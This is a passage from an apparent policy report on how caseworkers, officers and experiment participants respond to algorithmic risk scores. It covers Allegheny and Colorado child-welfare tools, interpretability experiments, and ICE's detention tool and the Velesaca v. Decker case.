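The investigators' findings support the workers' choices. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county provided services in more than half of those whose score was too low, but in only 15% of the others. This check is not fully independent, because investigators may have relied on the same family history as the hotline workers.

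The recalculated scores also have a weakness, because the county may change whom it lists as the suspected abuser as a case develops, and the rerun used the later entry. If an investigation prompted the change, the study judged the decision to investigate by a score which that decision had helped produce. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the false zeros.

### Whether workers knew

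The study provides no evidence that workers knew about the fault. The screen showed only the score and the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the screen had also displayed the tool's inputs, which implies that they did not detect it.

However, workers could read the family's correct history in the county's data system, and they also had the caller's account. A worker who read about four earlier reports and then saw a low score might have thought the score odd, or might have paid it little attention because they had already decided from the history. The decision would have been the same either way, so the study can't show which happened.

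The order in which screeners work makes the second explanation plausible. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a screener in Allegheny who reviews the allegations and the family's records before running the tool. The screener probably has a view of the case by the time the score appears.

Workers did take the tool into account, though. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after introducing the tool, but it chose different ones. Among reports that deserved the label based on their recalculated scores, the share that workers sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%. Workers also kept relying on other information, which limited the damage from wrong scores.

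These workers had learned to judge reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would handle faulty scores as well. A follow-up study of the same fault, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated better for the errors. This finding is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what would happen in an office where nobody had ever worked without a score.

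The Associated Press reported that families in Allegheny and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores. If a worker accepted a faulty score, the family could not point out the mistake.

### A trial that gave some teams the score

The fault shows how workers handled wrong scores, but not whether correct scores helped children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether they did, using a similar tool in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, a computer randomly chose which families' scores the decision team could see. The trial covered 4,681 children. Each team had about five members, who read the report aloud, looked up records, checked the score if they had one, and talked until they agreed.

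Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The 21% figure comes from the February 2026 version of Grimon and Mills's paper; it was 29% in the January 2025 version.

The 21% is uncertain. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100. The result is firmer for a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had named the six components in advance but not the index. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, they added the details of the hospital measures in September 2022, after the trial had ended but when they had only just received the codebooks for the data.

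The improvement seems to have come from choosing better among families with similar scores. Teams with the score investigated about the same share of reports as teams without it, roughly 30%, and the share hardly varied with the score in either group. When teams with the score investigated, they found an injured child about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for the other teams. The children they decided not to investigate also suffered somewhat less harm later.

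To explain how the score helped people who did not follow it, Grimon and Mills suggest that it saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and freed them to think about what had changed. The tool did not use the new allegation, so the team always had information to add. In notes on the discussions, teams with the score were more likely to use words about time, such as "new" and "prior", and to mention siblings or custody, by about 4 percentage points each. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. These findings fit the explanation but do not prove it, because the same notes could reflect a general reminder to take more care.

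Teams knew what the tool predicted and what kinds of records it used. Before the trial, they had practised on examples in which the score was a poor guide, such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse. They got no explanation of individual scores, and the designers and the county had agreed to keep even the list of factors in the final model secret. So people can benefit from a tool without knowing its weights, at least if they know what it leaves out. The trial can't show how much that knowledge helped, because the teams with and without scores had the same training.

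Grimon and Mills also conclude that people with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone. The trial had no group in which the tool alone determined whom to investigate, so they simulated one by assuming that the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated. Even with assumptions that favoured the tool, the real teams did slightly better under realistic estimates of what an investigation achieves. But the difference in harm was too small to distinguish from chance, so the trial provides weaker evidence that the workers improved on the score than that it helped them.

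### Smaller effects elsewhere

Other counties have seen less change. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large western county whose computer system could show scores to morning teams but not to afternoon teams. They report that access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk families and had little effect on decisions about high-risk ones, and that its effect shrank over time. Adding up the coefficients in their most detailed model gives a fall in the investigation rate of about 9 percentage points for families rated low or medium, and of 2 to 4 points for the rest, with wide margins of error.

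The study's design is weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract describes a comparison of mornings and afternoons both before and after the tool arrived, which would account for any lasting difference between them. But unreliable timestamps made this impossible, according to a later section of the paper. The morning and afternoon teams did see different cases, and after the tool arrived the morning teams investigated a larger share of them, 48% against 37%. The paper reports the opposite effect from a smaller sample with statistical adjustments.

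The study found that teams consulted the score more often as the months passed, but its effect faded. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either absorbed the tool's lessons or learned to look at the score and disregard it. In the second case, usage logs would show staff opening the tool more often even though the score no longer influenced them.

Recordings of meetings give some support to that possibility. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues transcribed 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after a scoring tool was introduced there. The teams discussed 207 reports and could see a score for some of them. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. The researchers found only two instances where a high score changed a decision.

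When a score conflicted with their own view, caseworkers explained that the tool gave too much weight to history or lacked context. Both criticisms were accurate. But they apply to every family with a history, so knowing these limits is not enough to tell whether a particular score is wrong, and a caseworker could use them to dismiss a correct warning as easily as a faulty one.

The two Colorado studies seem to conflict, because scores that almost never change decisions can hardly keep children out of hospital. Part of the explanation may be that a transcript reveals a change of mind only if someone says it aloud. A score that prompted a caseworker to ask about a new boyfriend would affect the decision even if nobody mentioned the score again. The counties also differed, and the Douglas County teams were still getting used to their tool. The hospital study may also have overestimated the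 benefit, since its injury figure was revised and the size of the effect is not settled.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a newer randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received the score along with the usual case records. They arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The score seems to have worked by directing supervisors' attention to the children it ranked highest, whereas the Colorado teams did not focus on their own highest-scoring children.

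### When the score came with a default

Allegheny's label makes investigation the default for the highest-scoring families, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool reduced racial disparities mainly among these families. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. Using reports from 2010 to 2020, the researchers estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points, and that the gap in removals from the home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or nearly half.

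A narrower gap can mean fewer investigations of Black families or more investigations of White ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw some of both in the tool's first 17 months. Among families whose scores qualified for the label, investigations rose for both groups, and slightly more for White children, so some White families whom workers would previously have left alone now received a visit. Such a visit can help a child in danger, but it is an intrusion on parents who had done nothing wrong, even though it appears as progress in the equality statistics.

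Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that children in both groups were better off because both kinds of error fell. They counted a decision not to investigate as an error if the county later removed the child, and a decision to investigate as an error if the county did not. This measure is imperfect because the county itself decides on removals and is more likely to find grounds for one in a home it has visited.

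*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research on the same tool that seems to conflict with this finding. That research found that decisions based on the score alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never meant the tool to decide alone, so the comparison is only theoretical. Both findings can be true, because workers with the tool may treat families more equally than workers did before, and more equally than the tool would alone.

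The people who built these tools also took part in some of the research. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) names Vaithianathan as the leader of the team that built its tool and Putnam-Hornstein as a member. The two wrote the study on disparities with one other researcher, and Vaithianathan also co-wrote the comparison of mornings and afternoons. Her centre built the tool in the Colorado trial and supplied the scores and random assignments, though Grimon and Mills ran the analysis. Eiermann and colleagues, who did not help build the Douglas County tool, found the least evidence that scores changed decisions. It would help if outsiders repeated the favourable results, though the developers' involvement is no reason to dismiss them, and they include some unflattering details.

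### What differs from immigration detention

When ICE's tool stopped recommending release, officers hardly increased their overrides, and releases fell by about half. In Allegheny, workers' decisions kept following the facts of the case even when the score on the screen was wrong. Several differences between the two settings could explain this, though some have better evidence than others.

**Independent information** is the best-supported explanation. The workers' decisions followed the recalculated scores more closely than the displayed ones, but a worker who saw only the displayed score could not have known for which families it was wrong. The workers must therefore have used information from the call, the records or both. Hotline workers had to review the report to do their job, whereas ICE supervisors could decide from a summary page.

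Group discussion is a weaker explanation. It may have helped in Colorado, where Grimon and Mills found some signs of fairer decisions in larger teams, although the county did not assign team sizes at random. But it isn't necessary. In Allegheny one worker makes a recommendation and a supervisor approves it, much as at ICE, and this arrangement still limited the harm from faulty scores.

Whether a tool recommends an action matters, but workers do not always follow the recommendation. The Colorado tool gave a number without recommending a decision. Allegheny's label was close to an instruction, yet workers still closed a third of the reports that carried it. The largest effects on racial disparities nevertheless appeared where the label applied, which suggests that a default does influence decisions. Colour may have a similar effect. In the western county, families just above the line between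 "high" and "very high", where the display turned from orange to red, were more likely to be investigated than those just below it. Haim and Vaithianathan found no such jump at most of the other lines, and at the lowest one the rate unexpectedly fell, so this result needs to be replicated. If it holds, an agency could change decisions by moving the line for red, without recommending anything.

Professional discretion is the hardest difference to assess. Child-protection workers can do serious harm by leaving a child with a violent parent or by sending an investigator to a family that needed no help. They can also investigate only a limited number of families, so choosing one often means passing over another. ICE's officers had formal discretion too, but their leaders wanted more detention, and many of the officers seem to have agreed. No study has given the same tool to workers under different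 orders, so nobody can say how much of the contrast between the two groups comes from discretion.

Better feedback probably doesn't explain it. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to families after making their recommendations, at least before they had the tool. Like ICE's officers, they had little chance to find out from experience when they had been wrong.

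Allegheny's fault was also a different kind of change. It gave the tool wrong facts, which a worker with the right facts could spot. If the county had instead quietly lowered the threshold for the label from 18 to 16, workers would have had no wrong fact to find. A worker who thought a family needed no visit could still have asked to close the report, with or without the label.

Allegheny openly changed its tool's configuration in late 2018, when it replaced the first version with a second. Researchers could compare decisions about families whom the two versions scored differently, just before and just after the switch. With a record of what the county told its workers, this comparison would be a closer test of the ICE problem than the fault was.

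## Experiments on whether understanding a tool improves review

Allegheny's hotline workers compensated for many faulty scores, apparently without knowing about the fault. They might have done even better if they had known more about the tool. Trials in working agencies can't settle this, because they usually vary whether officials see a score, not how well they understand it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a randomised trial in real bail hearings. The judge's decisions sometimes departed from the PSA's recommendations, whether or not the judge had seen them, and the PSA tended to be harsher when the two differed. The trial can't show whether a judge who knew the point values would have made better choices about when to depart from the recommendations.

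Laboratory experiments can directly vary how much reviewers know about a tool, and so far they provide little evidence that explaining a tool helps reviewers catch its mistakes. In the most thorough experiment, people who saw how a model worked became better at predicting its output but worse at correcting a large error. A warning about the particular case helped more than seeing how the model worked.

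These experiments measure whether officers trust a tool, whether they agree with its recommendations, and whether they catch its errors. Suppose a tool recommends detaining a woman because it counted a charge that a court had dismissed. An officer who distrusts the tool may agree anyway to save time, and one who trusts it may still notice the dismissed charge. Only catching the error shows that the review worked, and researchers can measure that only in cases where they know the right answer.

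### Seeing how a model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues report four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same flats and the same predicted prices, but only some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model used either two facts about the flat or eight.

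The researchers invented a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms to see who would correct the pricing model. The model overpriced the flat because it did not account for the balance between bedrooms and bathrooms.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had learned how it worked. But on ordinary flats they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom flat, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices nearer the US average, gave the same results.

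The results were less clear-cut for a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms. Seeing the formula made no reliable difference to how far people moved from the model's price, but in both experiments people who saw a formula estimated the flat's actual selling price less accurately than people who did not. People who had no model estimated it more accurately than people who had one, apparently because the model's advice led people away from a judgement they could have made on their own.

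In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the simple, visible model than in the complex, hidden one (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. If an agency explained its tool to officers, their stated trust in it would be a poor guide to how they used it.

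Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat itself. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the visible eight-fact model produced the worst results, including the least accurate estimates. If distraction is the explanation, showing a supervisor all of the more than 100 factors in ICE's tool, with their points, could make a careless review worse.

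### A first estimate or a warning

The third experiment asked 1,000 people to estimate every price before they knew there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model with a quantity called weight of advice:

$$W = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the simple, visible model and the complex, hidden one. It barely changed when the researchers presented the hidden model's predictions as the work of a "Human Expert", so people's deference was not specific to machines.

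This time, seeing the formula made people neither better nor worse at correcting the model's estimates for the odd flats. Perhaps they had noticed the strange layout while making their own estimates. But the experiment also cut the practice round from ten flats to three and left the model out of that round, so making their own estimates first may not be the only reason the result changed.

The fourth experiment tested a warning on 800 people. Half of them saw a red message above each odd flat, with a note about its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and a request to take it into account. As before, among people who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula corrected the model's inflated prices less. People who got the message moved further from those prices, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

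The researchers could write that warning only because they had read the model's formula and seen that it overvalued extra bathrooms, so they knew where it would fail. Knowing how the model worked exposed the error to people looking for flaws, but not to people pricing a flat. Researchers found the apparent coding mistake in ICE's mandatory detention module in a similar way, by comparing the tool's rules with the statute. An analyst who reads a tool's configuration carefully could write the officer a short note about what they find, for example that a "high flight risk" rating depends entirely on a date of entry. A separate experiment would need to test whether officers would act on such a note.

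### Risk scores for defendants and borrowers

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, used a task closer to an officer's than pricing flats. They asked 1,156 online workers to estimate the chance that a released defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, and 732 to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Each person judged 40 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The risk scores came from models about as accurate as those in use.

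One group saw no score, and another saw the score as a plain number. The other four groups saw the score with one addition:

- an answer form already filled in with the score;
- a request for their own estimate before the score appeared;
- a list of the facts that had pushed the score notably up or down;
- the true outcome after each case.

Green and Chen hoped that the list of facts would stop people from double counting what the score already included.

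They rated each estimate with the formula

$$S = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the estimated chance and $y$ is 1 if the bad outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A person who estimated 30% for a defendant who then missed court scored 0.51. An estimate of 70% would have scored 0.91. In the pretrial task, people averaged 0.768 and the model alone scored 0.803.

Every group with a score did reliably better than the group without one, except the group that learned the outcomes. People who made their own estimate first did best in both tasks. The group with the list of facts and the group with the plain number both beat the group with no score, so this comparison does not show that the explanation added anything.

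Learning the outcomes did not help, which is surprising because feedback is an obvious way to train officers. Part of the reason may be that a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If a man with a 20% risk of missing court does miss it, the score may still have been right, but a reviewer who has just seen it happen may rate the next defendant's risk too high.

In all the groups, people could not judge how accurate they or the tool had been. They also failed to rely on the tool more when it was more accurate. To measure reliance, Green and Chen compared each estimate $p$ with the score $r$ and with $b$, the average estimate for the same case by people who had not seen a score:

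$$I = \frac{p - b}{r - b}$$

If people without a score put a defendant's risk at 30%, the tool puts it at 50%, and a reviewer who sees the score puts it at 40%, the tool's influence is 0.5, because the reviewer's estimate is halfway between the other two. For people who gave their own estimate before seeing the score, that estimate was the starting point instead. Good reviewers would be influenced more by sound scores than by poor ones. The participants were not, even when they had an explanation.

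Explanations did not remove racial bias either. The pretrial model did not use race, but participants could see each defendant's race, and in every group they responded to the scores differently for Black and white defendants. *Disparate Interactions*, by Green and Chen, had reported an earlier experiment in which people's responses to a score raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

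These results support Green's view that people struggle to tell good advice from bad. They provide much less evidence about the value of a reviewer who has information the tool lacks. The borrowers' profiles contained exactly the seven facts the model used, and the defendants' profiles contained the model's five plus race and gender. Participants therefore had almost nothing legitimate to add, whereas Allegheny's workers had information of their own.

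### Officials who already have a view

Officers also bring experience to these decisions. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, surveyed 124 Dutch police officers in 2021, giving each up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to cut off the fleeing suspects, and the officer then chose between them. The researchers had asked other officers which place police would favour. For the robbery, they named the place near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars.

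The system recommended either the favoured place or the other one, at random. Half the versions included a reason, such as that robbery suspects often flee by motorway. The officers then rated how far they trusted the recommendation, from 1 to 7:

| Recommendation | Average trust, no reason given | Average trust, reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Matched police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against police judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |

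After statistical adjustment, officers trusted advice about 0.4 points more when it matched their professional judgement. Giving a reason had no significant effect, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.40, so a modest benefit remains possible.

Selten and colleagues found that officers' trust in a recommendation was above the midpoint of the scale even when it contradicted their own judgment and came without an explanation. Their conclusion, at one point, that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought is therefore stronger than their figures support. Trust was also fairly weakly linked to following the advice. Each extra point of trust was associated with roughly 25% higher odds of following it, and this result only just reached statistical significance.

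The scenarios had no right answer, because nobody knew which way the suspects had gone. An officer who rejected unwelcome advice may have corrected an error or ignored a good tip. Selten and colleagues recognise both possibilities. They see officers' discretion as a check on faulty recommendations, but expect officers to miss errors that agree with their own biases. They also cite an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which algorithmic advice did not override people's stereotypes, and people were more likely to trust advice that fitted those stereotypes.

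If officers behave this way about detention, the direction of a change to the tool matters as much as whether they know about it. Officers who already favour detention would put up little resistance to a new setting that produces more "detain" recommendations, but would be more likely to question a change towards release. ICE's officers, who overrode most release recommendations and almost no detention ones, fit this pattern.

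Other professionals have followed bad advice even when the task had a right answer. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. The EDPS proposes showing users how confident the system is and training them in its limits, but it reports no test of either measure.

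The two studies may be compatible. The police rated their trust in a new system on questions where they had strong expectations, while the radiologists had to find the right reading. Selten and colleagues add that automation bias has appeared mainly in fields where people have long used reliable systems, so police might become less sceptical with use.

Explanations may affect the public more. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments in which any form of explanation increased citizens' trust in a police system's recommendations. It suggests that people may value the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. The added trust would be welcome if the system deserved it, but an explanation that reassures people regardless of its content does not help them find mistakes, and an agency could use one to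 win acceptance for a poor tool.

### What short tasks leave out

In these tasks, no superior could reverse the reviewer's decision or blame them for it. In the flat-pricing experiments, a person risked nothing by ignoring the model, because the payment was fixed. An ICE officer who released someone against the tool's advice had to justify it to a supervisor, and the decision was sometimes overturned. An explanation might therefore change an officer's mind without changing the decision. The experiments probably make acting on knowledge look easier than it is.

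Caseload could also change the results. Participants in Green and Chen's study judged 40 short profiles in one sitting, whereas an officer may handle thousands of cases over several years. Officers might learn a formula so well that it no longer distracted them, which would make disclosure more useful than it was in the experiments with flats. Or they might stop reading a warning that appeared on every third file. An hour-long experiment can't show which would happen.

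Predicting an outcome is also only part of deciding what to do. Green and Chen (2020) raise the concern in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that risk scores could make officials focus on reducing risk at the expense of other aims. A judge might predict more accurately who will miss court and still give too little weight to a defendant's liberty. Under the scoring rule in the 2019 experiment, that judge's score would have improved.

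### How to test an unannounced change

The experiments on explanation kept the tool the same, so they do not test what happens when an agency changes it. Bansal and colleagues did change their automated assistant halfway through a game, to compare two kinds of update. An experiment that fits the ICE case would compare reviewers who know about a change with reviewers who don't.

Such an experiment would use real officers and constructed files, so that keeping some officers uninformed could not harm anyone in detention. The officers would get a written policy that determined the correct decision in each file. For example, it might require release for anyone with a fixed address, no violent record and no missed hearing in the past year. They would first work through perhaps 60 files with a tool whose recommendations usually matched the policy, to learn when to rely on it. The researchers would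 then add points for renting by the month, so that the tool recommended detention for some people who should be released under the policy.

A random half of the officers would receive a dated notice of the new factor and its points, and the other half would receive nothing. Both would then review the same 40 files. Suppose the tool was wrong in 10 of them, and the average officer in each group produced these invented results:

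| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Correct recommendations overridden, out of 30 | 1 | 5 |
| All overrides | 3 | 11 |
| Wrong final decisions | 9 | 9 |

The notice would have nearly quadrupled the overrides without reducing the number of wrong decisions. Officers would have caught more errors, but they would also have become suspicious of sound advice. The notice might still be worthwhile if the errors they caught were more serious than the ones they introduced. A study that measured only trust or agreement would miss this trade-off.

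A third group, whose tool never changed, would show how much officers' reviews change through boredom or practice. Before revealing the study's purpose, the researchers should ask all the officers whether they noticed a change in the tool and what they thought it was, because some who received no notice might have worked it out and some who received one might have forgotten it.

Experiments should also vary the kind of change made to the tool. A notice would probably make more difference after a threshold is lowered, which leaves no clue on the screen, than after a change that displays "detain" beside "medium".

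To test whether officers accept errors because they don't understand the tool or because they are obeying management, the researchers could repeat the comparison with a message from a senior manager asking officers to follow the tool. If informed officers caught more errors than uninformed ones only when there was no message, the informed officers who received it would have understood the change and gone along with it anyway. ICE's records for 2017 could not distinguish between these explanations.

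## What the law asks of the human decision-maker, and who answers for the result

In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defender's office, sued ICE on behalf of people whom its New York office had arrested and detained without bond. The central question in the case, *Velesaca v. Decker*, was whether officers were still making their own decisions. ICE argued that its officers made every final decision. The judge looked at how rarely they released anyone and ruled against the agency. The lawsuit also revealed an e-mail in which ICE told its field offices about the 2017 change to its risk tool.

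### The duty and the figures

While the US government decides whether to deport someone, immigration law lets it detain them or release them, either on conditions or on a bond of at least $1,500. A regulation gives that choice to an officer, who may release a person if they show that they are not dangerous and will probably attend their hearings. In *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020), Judge Hellerstein noted that the Supreme Court had read similar wording to require "some level of individualized determination". ICE did not dispute that it had this duty.

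The duty governs how the officer decides and doesn't guarantee anyone's release. Velesaca had two convictions for drunk driving, and an immigration judge refused him bond a few days after the suit began. An officer who detained him after weighing that record would have met the duty, but one who detained him because the office released nobody would have broken it, even if the paperwork looked the same.

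The law also bars federal courts from reviewing an officer's discretionary judgement in a single case, so the plaintiffs had to prove a policy from a pattern. They relied on the declaration by Hausman, whose yearly totals for the New York office give these results for everyone it assessed:

| Period | Decisions | Released | Bond set | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 and 2014 | 9,079 | 22% | 18% | 60% |
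| 2015 | 1,926 | 6% | 2% | 92% |
| 2016 | 1,524 | 6% | 0.1% | 94% |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 1,003 | 4% | 0.2% | 96% |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 6,901 | 2% | 0.1% | 98% |

According to the declaration, release or bond made up about 29% of cases before 6 June 2017 and under 2% afterwards, but most of the fall came in 2015, when ICE rebuilt the tool around President Obama's priorities and stopped it from recommending bond. The office also assessed half as many people that year as in 2014, so part of the fall may reflect a narrower choice of whom to arrest. The totals also include people whom ICE had no legal power to release. In 2018, ICE had marked more than 40% of those it detained as mandatory cases.

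Hellerstein thought it unnecessary to fix the exact date of the change, and he was right that he did not need it to show that the office's practice had changed. The date mattered more for the remedy, because his injunction barred the New York office from using practices "more stringent or more onerous" than those before 6 June 2017. In the five months before that date, the office had already been detaining 96% of people without bond.

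### ICE's answer that officers decide

William Joyce, a deputy director of ICE's New York office, swore that the office had no policy of refusing release and considered each person's circumstances. Of the 2,477 people it arrested in the 2019 fiscal year, 2,108 had criminal convictions or pending charges, and he said that more people nationwide were missing their hearings. ICE's lawyers said that a supervisor made the final decision after using the tool, which left authority "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". They also pointed out that the tool was leaving more cases to supervisors and that staff were departing from its recommendations more often.

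ICE was right about who held formal authority, since the tool could not detain anyone. But Hellerstein tested ICE's claim against the results. If criminal records explained the detentions, the share of people with records should have jumped when releases fell. ICE did not claim that it had, and arrests of people without records had risen. The extra referrals also did not explain why supervisors then refused to release almost everyone. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that a no-release policy existed, although nobody had produced a written version.

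Other courts had reasoned the same way. In one case that Hellerstein cites, a federal agency had applied its schedule of fines in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only 8. In another, two ICE offices had refused every application for parole (temporary release) from asylum seekers over eight months, although ICE had previously granted more than 90%.

This approach uses outcomes to judge whether officers exercised discretion, which works when almost nobody is released. It would probably miss a new setting that cut releases from 30% to 20%, even though that would also keep many people in custody. A nearly uniform result can also reflect officers' real judgment if nearly everyone in custody is dangerous or likely to abscond. Against that explanation, the complaint cited the fact that immigration judges granted bond to roughly 40% of people at full bond hearings. That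 figure is hard to reconcile with an office that detained 98%, although it doesn't mean that ICE was wrong about 40% of people, because the judges decided weeks later and often had more evidence.

### The e-mail of 6 June 2017

After the injunction, the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained an e-mail that ICE had sent to its field offices on 6 June 2017, the day after the tool last recommended release in New York. In it, ICE announced the update, including the removal of the release recommendation, and explained that the tool's recommendations would "now be compliant" with the new administration's executive orders (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020, *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction*).

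Bonnington's guess in 2018 that ICE employees had "no idea" about the change therefore looks wrong. An office that received the e-mail could not have been wholly unaware, even if some officers did not read it. Hausman later estimated that releases fell by about half when the tool changed. Because the software and the announcement arrived together, that estimate measures their combined effect.

Officers may still have missed the half of the change that concerned flight risk. Belsher and colleagues report that ICE altered the flight-risk points in the same update. Since 2015 the tool had added 14 points for an unlawful entry after the start of 2014, 1 point if the date was unknown, and none for an earlier entry. From June 2017 it appears to have added 14 points in all three cases, which was enough for a high rating unless the person had strong ties. The change helps explain the steep rise in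 high flight-risk ratings in New York after 2016.

An officer who read the announcement would have known that the tool no longer recommended release. The brief quotes no explanation of the points, so the officer may not have known about them. A man who had lived in Queens since 1998 could now appear on the screen as a high flight risk solely because of how he had arrived.

### From the injunction to the settlement

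ICE asked the court to replace the injunction with an order barring it from denying release without individual decisions. Hellerstein called that wording "useless" because it did not identify the conduct he had forbidden. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, ICE then appealed but withdrew the appeal in October 2020.

The following month, the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Judith Almodovar, an acting assistant director of the New York office, about what it had done to comply. She testified that the office had not tried to identify practices that had become stricter since June 2017. It had held two training sessions and introduced a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons. "We didn't change any practices," she said. "We only added the worksheet." Nobody was assigned to review the completed sheets, and officers still considered the modified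 tool's recommendations.

The parties settled in March 2022. ICE did not concede that it had ever had a no-release policy, but agreed not to adopt one in New York and to decide each case individually. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) required officers to fill in a signed worksheet for each person and attend training for three years. Over the same period, ICE had to send the plaintiffs' lawyers the worksheets every month and the tool's scores, recommendations and final decisions every quarter.

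The settlement required ICE to tell officers that the tool could not recommend plain release or release on bond, that both options were nevertheless always available for the people covered, and that "the RCA is not the final decisionmaker". It also let ICE change the tool. If a change removed one of the listed data fields, ICE had to notify the plaintiffs' lawyers, but the settlement did not require it to notify them of a new threshold or different points.

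The settlement unintentionally tested whether telling officers about a setting changes their decisions, with poor results. Between March 2022 and February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%, according to Newsday. Bond was slightly more common than before the injunction, but release was rarer. Both became even rarer towards the end of that period. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody from January 2024 to February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect in New York* (2025).

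Hellerstein ruled in 2025 that ICE was violating the settlement because it had made no meaningful changes. He ordered the agency to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. He also extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply, as The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* explains.

The figures show that an instruction and a form were not enough in an office whose managers denied that anything needed to change. They are not evidence that informing officers is always useless, because there was no comparison group and ICE alone controlled the content of the training.

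### May an elected administration set the policy?

ICE might have made a stronger argument by pointing out that voters had elected a president who promised stricter enforcement, that he had directed the department by executive order to detain more people, and that the tool applied that order across thousands of officers' decisions. On this view, an officer who released people because he disagreed with the policy would have been the one acting without authority. Using the same setting for everyone also treats people more equally than letting each officer choose.

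Some law supports this argument. Hellerstein's opinion cites a Supreme Court ruling that the need for individual decisions does not rule out "reasonable presumptions and generic rules". It also cites rulings that an agency may change its policy if it gives a reasoned explanation. An administration could therefore probably tell officers to presume that people with recent violent convictions should stay in custody, as long as the officers could still consider contrary evidence.

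ICE did not use this defence in New York. It denied having a no-release policy and did not claim that one would be lawful. Hellerstein noted that ICE acknowledged such a policy would conflict with immigration law, at least unless the agency first published a proposed rule and took public comments. So the case did not decide how far an administration may go with presumptions short of a total ban on release.

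Even so, the argument that the 2016 election justified the setting has two weaknesses in this case. First, an administration that wants credit for a policy has to admit to it, but ICE told its field offices that the tool carried out the executive orders and then relied in court on its officers' independence. Second, by the same reasoning, the 2020 election should have led someone to reconsider the setting. President Biden revoked the main 2017 order on his first day in office, in January 2021, but the settlement shows that the tool still could not recommend release in March 2022.

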